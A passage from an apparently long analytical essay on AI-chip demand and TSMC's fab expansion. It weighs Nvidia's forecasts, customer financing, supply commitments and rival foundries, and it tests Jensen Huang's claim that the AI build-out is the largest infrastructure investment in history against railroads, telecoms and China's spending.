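TSMC then acted on what it had learned. When Thompson wrote, the midpoint of its planned range for 2026 capex was about 32 percent above the previous year's spending. The July increase brought that to about 51 percent, and TSMC also added N3 fabs, contrary to its past practice. It did so without losing a major customer to Samsung or Intel, so Thompson was wrong that only competition would make it invest more. He may still be right that TSMC would have moved sooner with a strong rival. In October, Wei said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

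The checks have weaknesses. Like Huang, hyperscalers that are short of chips benefit from telling TSMC to build. A visit to a data-centre site can confirm that the building and the power connection exist, but not that the tenant can pay the rent in 2029. On the October call, the analyst Laura Chen asked how TSMC would avoid overbuilding if power, component shortages or recent funding problems held AI back. Funding is the hardest of these to check from outside, and it is the strongest reason to doubt Huang's forecast.

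### The case that demand will fall short

Many of Nvidia's customers need help to pay for what they want. In August, Nvidia wrote that many AI clouds (companies that rent out AI computing) and model makers were "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". It has therefore begun to support some of them with its own credit. It guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations for a data-centre campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will lease space for 20 years and, with limited exceptions, use only Nvidia's equipment. The guarantee takes effect in stages, starting in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

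The deal makes sense for Nvidia if OpenAI does well. Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment at the site could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. But if OpenAI ran out of money, Nvidia would lose those sales and also have to meet the guarantee. TSMC would lose wafer orders too, even if all the buildings and power lines its teams had inspected were ready.

The investor Tomasz Tunguz saw signs of strain in Nvidia's accounts. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion at the end of July, 64 percent more than three months earlier, while revenue grew 18 percent. Nvidia's average wait for payment rose from 45 days to 60. Tunguz wrote that it had stayed between 43 and 46 days for the previous eight quarters, but Nvidia's *Q3FY26 CFO Commentary* gives 53 days for the quarter ending in October 2025 and 54 for the one before, so the rise was less unusual than he thought. Colette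 Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, attributed the rise to longer payment terms for some customers with good credit ratings, which makes it poor evidence that weaker customers were struggling to pay.

Sceptics also worry that Nvidia depends on a handful of hyperscalers. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from ...*, presented Kress's statement that about half comes from other customers as the toughest rebuttal yet to those who see a bubble. In the quarter to October, those other customers provided $47.5 billion, or 44 percent, of data center revenue, and hyperscalers provided $60.1 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

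This rebuttal is weaker than it looks. Nvidia said in its August commentary that some of the demand from AI clouds comes from hyperscalers renting computing there, so hyperscalers account for more of its business than the split suggests. Tunguz points out that Nvidia's other customers have less cash and weaker credit. Selling more to them would make Nvidia less dependent on four or five giants but increase its risk of not being paid.

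Demand could also fall short if AI companies learned to do the same work with fewer chips. In October, Wei argued that open models would instead increase demand for advanced chips, because they make AI more efficient and cheaper to adopt, so more people use it. This has been true so far, but it will remain true only if usage keeps growing faster than efficiency, and nobody knows whether that will last for ten years.

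In a March keynote, Huang gave another answer to fears of a glut, saying that the rental price of Ampere, a generation of processors about six years old, was rising (Nvidia, 2026). This is good evidence that computing was scarce in early 2026, since customers would be unlikely to pay more for old chips if they could easily get new ones. It is less reassuring for the 2030s, because if accelerators stay useful for six years or longer, their owners can delay replacing them when money is tight. Nvidia's orders would then fall even if people used AI as much as before.

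Chip demand has collapsed after booms before. World chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, after the dot-com boom. Makers of telephone and internet equipment had lent customers money to buy their products and lost much of it when those customers failed. Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* (2026) compares Nvidia's figures with those of 1999. The comparison is fair on customer financing, but Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the quarter to October, so it could absorb losses that ruined weaker suppliers in 2001.

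None of this shows that demand will fall, and any drop would have to be large or early to leave TSMC with empty fabs. Phone and PC makers that AI companies have pushed out of N3 could take back some of the wafers, though probably at lower prices. They could not replace all the lost AI orders, because high-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, and smartphones only 21 percent.

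### How Huang's forecasts have turned out

Events in 2026 can't settle a forecast for 2036, but Huang and Nvidia also made predictions that are easier to check. In November 2025, Nvidia's executives said they could already see $500 billion of spending on its most advanced chips over the next 14 months, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). By that measure, Nvidia will probably fall slightly short. Its data-centre sales for the 15 months to January 2027 should total between $440 billion and $470 billion if it meets its latest outlook. But Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, had counted from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026, and data-centre sales over that period should comfortably pass $500 billion.

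Huang said in June that Nvidia had raised its capacity "by 2x for the second half" of 2026, but he did not say what he was comparing it with. If he meant the same period of 2025, the results match his figure almost exactly, since Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 103 percent from a year earlier and well above the $108 billion it had forecast in August. If he meant the first half of 2026, he was too optimistic, because Nvidia expects revenue for the six months to January 2027 to be only about 38 percent higher than in the previous six months.

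In September, Huang told reporters in Scotland that he expected to sell twice as many chips in the coming year. *Nvidia's Huang expects to sell twice as many chips next year* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Nvidia's official guidance was for revenue to grow by 70 percent in fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. Kress had said in August that this figure allowed for supply shortages and that customers' own forecasts "point to our growth doubling next year", according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026).

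Both forecasts could come true if Nvidia's average revenue per chip fell by about 15 percent. That could happen if Nvidia sold a larger share of cheaper chips, but its newest systems cost more than the old ones. More likely, Huang was describing what customers wanted, and Kress what TSMC and the memory makers could supply.

Kress has since moved closer to Huang's view. Nvidia raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 in November, and on 1 December she confirmed growth of about 75 percent, on a higher base than before (EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026)). That would bring revenue to about $740 billion, compared with almost $850 billion if it doubled. Huang was not in charge when Nvidia raised the forecast, because he had resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him ten days later while an independent investigation continued.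 Kress, who stood in for him, said Nvidia's plans were "completely still intact", so the growth forecast does not seem to depend on Huang's optimism alone.

In its latest outlook, Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, 12 percent more than in the quarter before. The January quarter has an extra week, however, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4 percent. Nvidia usually beats its outlook, as it did by 7 percent in the October quarter, so growth will probably be faster than the outlook implies. It could still be slower than the previous quarter's 20 percent.

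### Who pays if orders fall

If Huang is wrong about demand, Nvidia could lose a great deal of money on its purchase commitments, which have grown much faster than its sales.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue | Supply commitments at the end |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $50 billion |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $390 billion |

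At the rate Nvidia was spending in the quarter to October, $390 billion would pay for more than three years of production. If its revenue grows by 75 percent as planned, the same sum would last less than two years. So Nvidia will need most of what it has ordered if its forecast is right, but will have far too much if sales stop growing. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers total $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

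These promises protect memory makers more than TSMC. Nvidia said the increase from $119 billion to $279 billion was mainly for memory. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원*, reports that it came largely from long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Memory makers have good reason to ask for firm contracts before they build, because they are wary of another price collapse.

Nvidia's commitments so far also cover only about three years of growth, which is short compared with the life of a fab and with Huang's ten-year forecast. Of the $279 billion committed as of July, Nvidia was due to spend $267 billion by the end of January 2029 and $12 billion after that. The N3 fabs that TSMC plans to open in Tainan and Japan in 2028 will need orders well into the 2030s. The later increase to $390 billion may include longer contracts, but Nvidia had not yet published a breakdown by year when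 Kress spoke in December.

The costs can fall on Nvidia. In April 2025, the American government restricted sales to China of the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed for that market, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had agreed to buy. A customer usually bears the loss if it cancels after TSMC has made the wafers, but if it orders less for the following year, TSMC bears the cost of the idle machines unless a contract obliges the customer to buy.

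Nvidia can take on some of that risk by paying in advance or guaranteeing a minimum order. It is already doing this with smaller suppliers. In October, it announced deals worth billions of dollars to expand the supply of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts through 2028 in return for reserved capacity (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). It added agreements with two more substrate makers in November. Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026), which summarizes that announcement, also names TSMC as a partner, but says only that Vera Rubin uses its N5, N3 and CoWoS technologies.

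Nvidia could afford to do the same for wafer fabs. To cover the costs of the example fab, it would have to promise to buy 222,000 wafers a year for five years. That would cost about $22 billion in total, less than 6 percent of its present commitments. TSMC may not want such a deal, because it has plenty of cash and can charge more and choose among customers if it has not promised the capacity to one of them. But a long guarantee would do more than another speech by Huang to persuade TSMC to build faster than Wei thinks prudent.

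### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

Nvidia's other option is to buy wafers elsewhere, as Thompson recommends. Samsung made Nvidia's 2020 generation of gaming processors, but moving a leading AI accelerator to another manufacturer would be much riskier. If the yield were poor, Nvidia could lose far more in sales than it saved on wafers.

Samsung and Intel need large orders to justify new fabs and to gain the experience they need to improve, but each potential customer would prefer another company to go first. Samsung has found one willing customer in Tesla, which agreed in 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of AI chips from Samsung's plant in Texas. Intel still relies on TSMC to make some of its own advanced chips. In June, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Intel "a big, top customer" of TSMC and said it would remain one. Neither company seems able to supply a large share of Nvidia's accelerators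 before the end of the decade, though both could take some of the work that TSMC has no room for.

Musk's planned Terafab might have become a third rival, but TSMC is trying to bring it into its own network. The two sides' talks on sharing the plant's capacity had not settled who would own it, but Wei insisted in October that TSMC would have to operate it. Supply-chain sources cited by Chen (2026) in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* saw the October call as a sign that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly.

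If Musk's companies paid for the building and machines and TSMC ran them, TSMC would get more wafers without bearing most of the loss if demand fell. This would solve part of the problem Thompson describes, but it would not create the competition he wants. Customers would still depend on TSMC, and Terafab would draw on the same limited supply of EUV machines and experienced engineers as TSMC's other fabs. The talks were at an early stage, so Terafab is not yet a reason to expect more wafers for Nvidia.

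### Rival chip designers

TSMC would lose less than Nvidia if Google, Amazon or AMD took business from Nvidia. All three have their accelerators made at TSMC, so it would sell many of the same wafers to them instead. Total demand for AI chips could double TSMC's leading-edge output even if Nvidia's own orders grew much more slowly than Huang expects.

Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to fall in 2027 as AMD uses more, because AI agents need more server processors (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Nvidia could still get more chips with a smaller share. If, for example, CoWoS capacity grows by 60 percent, in line with TrendForce's forecast, and Nvidia's share falls from 60 to 50 percent, Nvidia would get a third more packaging than before.

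But a third more is far less than the doubling Huang predicted in September. Even if its share stayed the same, Nvidia would get only 60 percent more from TSMC and would have to get the rest from companies such as Amkor and SPIL. The packaging forecasts therefore fit Kress's 75 percent better than Huang's doubling. They also help explain why Nvidia is reserving so much supply so early. Some of its $390 billion of commitments keeps scarce parts away from its rivals, so the total reflects competition for market share as well as confidence in the market's growth.

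## Whether it is the largest infrastructure investment in history

In dollars, the AI build-out is already larger than any earlier American infrastructure boom. It may also become the largest relative to the US economy, but the railroads at their peak took a bigger share than AI has so far. China has probably spent more on its own infrastructure in a single year than the world is now spending on AI data centres. TSMC's fabs alone are far below the record for infrastructure, though they are at or near the record for chip plants.

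### What Huang was counting

Huang was answering a question in Taipei about new TSMC fabs. Chang and colleagues paraphrase him as calling the expansion the largest build-out "of its kind", which could refer just to chip plants. On other occasions, he has clearly meant AI infrastructure as a whole.

Huang was making the wider case well before the dinner. At the Computex trade fair in May 2025, he said AI was infrastructure, "just like the internet, just like electricity", and needed factories, according to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO Envisions AI Infrastructure Industry Worth 'Trillions of Dollars'* (2025). That August, he told analysts that the world would spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade. In Davos in January 2026, he said "a lot of estimates" put the total at $85 trillion over 15 years, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO says AI boom is fueling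 the 'largest' infrastructure buildout in history* (2026).

The two sums are hard to reconcile. The first works out to no more than about $800 billion a year, and the second to $5.7 trillion a year, nearly 5 percent of the world's current annual output. Huang did not name the estimates behind the larger figure.

The smaller figure already looks too low. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at more than $400 billion in 2025 and more than $800 billion in 2026. Even if their annual spending grew no further, it would total more than $4 trillion by 2030.

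Huang's claim is partly a forecast. In Davos he said only that the AI boom "has started" the largest build-out in history (AFP, 2026). *Jensen Huang says the $700 billion AI buildout is just the beginning* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he said in March that most of the work lay ahead. Spending to date therefore can't prove him wrong, but it shows how much further the build-out has to go.

### TSMC's fabs

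TSMC's 2026 capex budget of $60–64 billion is less than a tenth of what the five technology companies plan to spend. It will have spent about $230 billion from 2021 to 2026. By the rough estimate given earlier, doubling its total capacity might cost $1.1 trillion over ten years, or about $110 billion a year. American telecoms companies spent about twice that in 2000, adjusted for inflation.

The fabs look much bigger relative to Taiwan's economy. TSMC's 2026 budget is nearly 7 percent of the island's GDP of roughly $900 billion, about the same share as Britain spent on railways at the height of its railway boom. This figure somewhat overstates TSMC's investment in Taiwan, because the company is spending part of the money in Arizona and Japan.

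TSMC's programme is probably the largest that any chipmaker has undertaken, so if Huang did say "of its kind", he was probably right.

### What the technology companies are spending

In February, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend about $650 billion in 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies*, 2026). By July, their guidance had risen to $745 billion (Morales, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, 2026). The same four companies spent just over $200 billion in 2024 (Fortune, 2026). Oracle's spending brings the 2026 total above $800 billion.

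Morales also reports that the four had spent $1.1 trillion since 2023, and the headline describes the $745 billion as additional. But their total capex from 2023 through 2025 was at most about $800 billion, so the $1.1 trillion must already include the first half of 2026. Adding the two figures would count those six months twice.

Capex is only an approximate measure of AI investment. Amazon's includes warehouses, for example, while the total for the five companies leaves out smaller AI clouds, developers that build data centres for rent, and the rest of the world. In June, Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, estimated that companies and governments worldwide would invest almost $1 trillion in data centres in 2026. The technology companies have since raised their spending plans, so the total may now be somewhat higher.

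### Why the $3 trillion of commitments is a different number

By late October, the five companies had also committed to spend more than $3 trillion in future years, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of that total. IT Home's Chinese summary of the count divides the total into $1.3 trillion of lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Some of the leases run for up to 30 years, and some of the purchases are unrelated to data centres, such as Meta's consumer gadgets and the films and other content that Amazon and Alphabet license.

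Most of these purchases will become capex later. If Microsoft orders servers in 2026 for delivery in 2027, the order is a commitment in 2026 and capex in 2027. Adding today's commitments to future capex therefore counts the same servers twice. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) points out that the totals also do not show when the companies will pay.

Leases are harder to compare with construction. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a data centre and rents it out for $1 billion a year for 20 years. The tenant has committed $20 billion, but the building cost only half that. The rest of the rent covers interest, upkeep and the developer's profit.

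Lease commitments can also understate investment. Meta's first lease on Hyperion, its Louisiana campus, runs for four years from 2029 and commits the company to about $12.3 billion, according to iFeng, a Chinese outlet reporting a *Wall Street Journal* analysis. An earlier draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, from March, puts the total investment in Hyperion at about $30 billion. Meta can extend the lease to up to 20 years. It has promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves early, but it does not record that promise as a liability because it thinks it is unlikely to have to pay.

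The *Journal* also arrived at about $3 trillion, but for nine companies, including the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Its total therefore counts some chips more than once. When Meta orders accelerators and Nvidia orders the memory to build them, the total includes both orders, although the price Meta pays already covers the memory. Bloomberg's count avoids most of this double counting because it includes only the buyers.

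Nvidia's sales are also already part of its customers' capex. The analyst Paul Kedrosky used this to estimate 2025 AI capex at $312 billion, assuming that Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue, then $156 billion, was half of the total, according to Wccftech (2025).

It is reasonable to add TSMC's capex to the hyperscalers' capex for a single year, because the fabs and data centres under construction that year are separate. Over a decade, adding it would count the fabs twice, because TSMC recovers their cost through the price of its wafers, which ends up in the hyperscalers' capex. Figures for railway investment include the price of the rails but not the cost of the ironworks that made them, so a fair comparison leaves out the fabs.

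### Earlier build-outs

The table compares AI with earlier programmes in 2025 dollars and as a share of the GDP of the country that built them. For the American programmes, the average shares come from Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft and the peak shares from *Just how much are we spending on AI?* by the investor Tunguz.

| Programme | Years | Peak year | Spending that year | Share of GDP that year | Average share |
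|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1844–1850 | 1847 | about $7 billion | about 7% | – |
| US railroads | 1865–1890 | 1870 | $18 billion | 6.0% | 2.4% |
| US electrification | 1905–1925 | – | about $20 billion in 1925 | – | 1.1% |
| US highways | 1956–1973 | 1964 | $142 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| US telecoms | 1996–2003 | 2000 | $226 billion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| China, all infrastructure | 1990s onwards | about 2017 | $1.4–2.7 trillion | 8.5–17% | about 8.5% |
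| AI, five US companies | 2023 onwards | 2026 so far | about $800 billion | 2.5% | – |

The British figure comes from economic historians' estimate that railway companies spent about £44 million in 1847. Electrification has no peak figure, so its dollar amount is America's 1925 GDP multiplied by the average share. The nineteenth-century dollar amounts are all very rough, because few of the things people bought then have a close equivalent now.

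Both sources label their highway figures as Interstate spending, but the figures are far too high for that. The American government's final estimate of the Interstate system's cost, made in 1991, was about $129 billion. American GDP from 1956 to 1973 adds up to roughly $14 trillion, so even if the government had spent all the money by 1973, spending would have averaged only 0.9 percent of GDP. The published figures probably cover all roads. The Interstates alone were a much smaller programme than AI by every measure in the table except how long the result has lasted.

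China's programme is the hardest to measure, but it is the strongest counterexample to Huang's claim. McKinsey estimated that China spent about 8.5 percent of its GDP on infrastructure from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. That share of China's 2017 GDP would be about $1.4 trillion in today's money. China's official investment figures for that year are about twice as high, but they include the cost of land. Even the lower figure is well above Carnegie's estimate of almost $1 trillion for AI worldwide in 2026. It also equals about 1.3 percent of world GDP in 2017, compared with about 0.8 percent for AI spending now.

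It is fair to distinguish China's building, which included roads, railways, ports and power stations, from AI, which is a single technology. China's high-speed railways alone cost much less than AI data centres do. But Huang's own definition is also broad, since his stack of layers runs from energy to applications.

Tunguz ranks AI sixth among American programmes, behind both world wars and the New Deal, the public spending programme of the 1930s. The wars are a poor comparison, because most of the money went on soldiers and weapons. Tunguz's figure for AI, $500 billion for 2024, is also doubtful, because it is more than twice what the four biggest hyperscalers spent that year.

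### AI against the American railroads

The railroads show best how the ranking depends on the measure.

| Measure | US railroads | AI | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in the biggest year, 2025 dollars | $18 billion | about $800 billion | AI, by 44 times |
| Share of GDP in the biggest year | 6.0% | 2.5% | Railroads, by 2.4 times |
| Average share of GDP | 2.4% | 3.63% (projected) | AI, by 1.5 times |
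| Average share × number of years | 62% of a year's GDP | 29% of a year's GDP (projected) | Railroads, by 2.1 times |

The first row mostly reflects how much the American economy has grown since 1870. Almost any large modern project would cost more in dollars than the railroads did.

In the second row, $800 billion is 2.5 percent of an American GDP of about $32 trillion. But the five companies spend some of that abroad. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of hyperscalers' capex is in the United States, which would reduce AI's share to about 1.8 percent. To match the railroads' 6 percent, companies would have to invest about $1.9 trillion in the country in a single year. Many of the chips also come from Taiwan. Advisor Perspectives (2025) notes that national accounts subtract imports from GDP, so AI's share of GDP measures the amount spent rather than how much the spending adds to the American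 economy.

The third row uses Van Nieuwerburgh's September projection for 2025 to 2032. He estimates that a gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity costs about $41 billion and that American developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. That comes to $7.5 trillion, and early spending on projects due after 2032 raises the total to $10.3 trillion. He concludes that the build-out would be larger, relative to the economy, than America's canal, railroad, electrification, highway and telecoms booms. His estimate has risen by almost a third since his March draft, which projected 2.8 percent of GDP.

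Columbia Business School, where he teaches, says the 2.8 percent is larger than the railroad boom "at its peak", but the draft compares it with the railroads' average over 26 years, and at their peak the railroads took more than twice as much.

The projection may also be too high. Van Nieuwerburgh based it in March on announced and planned data centres, and developers do not build everything they announce. If the five companies' worldwide capex is a proxy for all American AI investment, that investment was about 1.3 percent of GDP in 2025 and 2.5 percent in 2026. To average 3.63 percent over the eight years, it would have to average about 4.2 percent from 2027 to 2032.

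AI investment would fall below the railroads' average if developers spent less than two-thirds of the projected amount. Britain's railway boom suggests this is a real possibility, since companies never built about a third of the line Parliament authorised at the boom's height.

The last row accounts for how long each boom lasted. Americans built railroads on a huge scale for 25 years, so even if the AI projection proves right, by 2032 they will have devoted only about half as much of their economic output to AI as they did to railroads. AI spending could catch up if building continued at the same pace until about 2042.

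### Whether chips count as infrastructure

A railway cutting or a road can last for more than a century, but most of the money for AI goes on equipment that its owners expect to replace within about six years. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example, a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for chips and other computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the buildings and $0.4 billion for the power connection. If the owner replaced the computing equipment every six years at the same price, it would spend $28 billion on that equipment over 30 years, compared with $2.6 billion on the buildings and power connection.

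If only the third of spending that goes to longer-lived assets counts as infrastructure, the projected AI build-out falls from 3.63 to about 1.15 percent of GDP. That is about the same share as electrification and less than half the railroads' average.

That comparison is too unfavorable to AI, because the railroad figures include locomotives and carriages as well as track. Early iron rails also sometimes wore out within ten years on busy lines, and people still regarded railways as infrastructure. Huang defines infrastructure by how it is used rather than how long it lasts. At Davos, he argued that every country should treat AI like electricity or roads, according to NVIDIA's *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'*. By that standard, a computer that thousands of businesses depend on is infrastructure even if its owner replaces it in 2032.

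Rising rents for Nvidia's old Ampere processors suggest that chips may also last longer than their owners expect. In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of the March keynote, Huang says this is because many kinds of program run on Nvidia's chips and the company keeps improving the software for old ones. But rents during a shortage are weak evidence of what a six-year-old chip will earn once supply catches up.

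The buildings and power supply will outlast the first set of chips, but new computers may not fit easily into old buildings. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that a traditional server rack used 5 to 10 kilowatts, while an Nvidia GB300 rack uses about 142 and needs liquid cooling. Many existing data centres cannot take such racks without extensive work, and those being built now could have the same problem in the 2030s. The power lines and substations are more likely to stay useful.

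The difference in lifespan would matter most if demand collapsed. After the telecoms bust of 2001, the unused fibre stayed in the ground, and internet companies later bought it cheaply and used it. A data centre full of idle accelerators would lose most of its value while its owner waited for customers. TSMC's fabs would hold up better because, like railways, they can last for decades. One of the two old fabs it is now closing dates from 1990.

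### Which versions of the claim hold

Huang is right if he means the largest private build-out in dollars or the largest programme of chip plants, but wrong if he means the largest share of a nation's output. The British and American railways both took a far larger share at their peaks than AI does now. If China's public works count as one programme, AI is not the largest in dollars either.

Huang's forecast that AI will eventually be the largest could still come true. If the world spent $85 trillion on AI in 15 years, that would exceed China's programme both in dollars and as a share of the world economy. Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion would exceed the American railroads' average, but would only roughly equal China's infrastructure spending in the eight years to 2019, assuming China kept spending 8.5 percent of its GDP. Carnegie's description of AI as "one of the largest peacetime industrial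 mobilizations in history" is easier to defend because it is already true.
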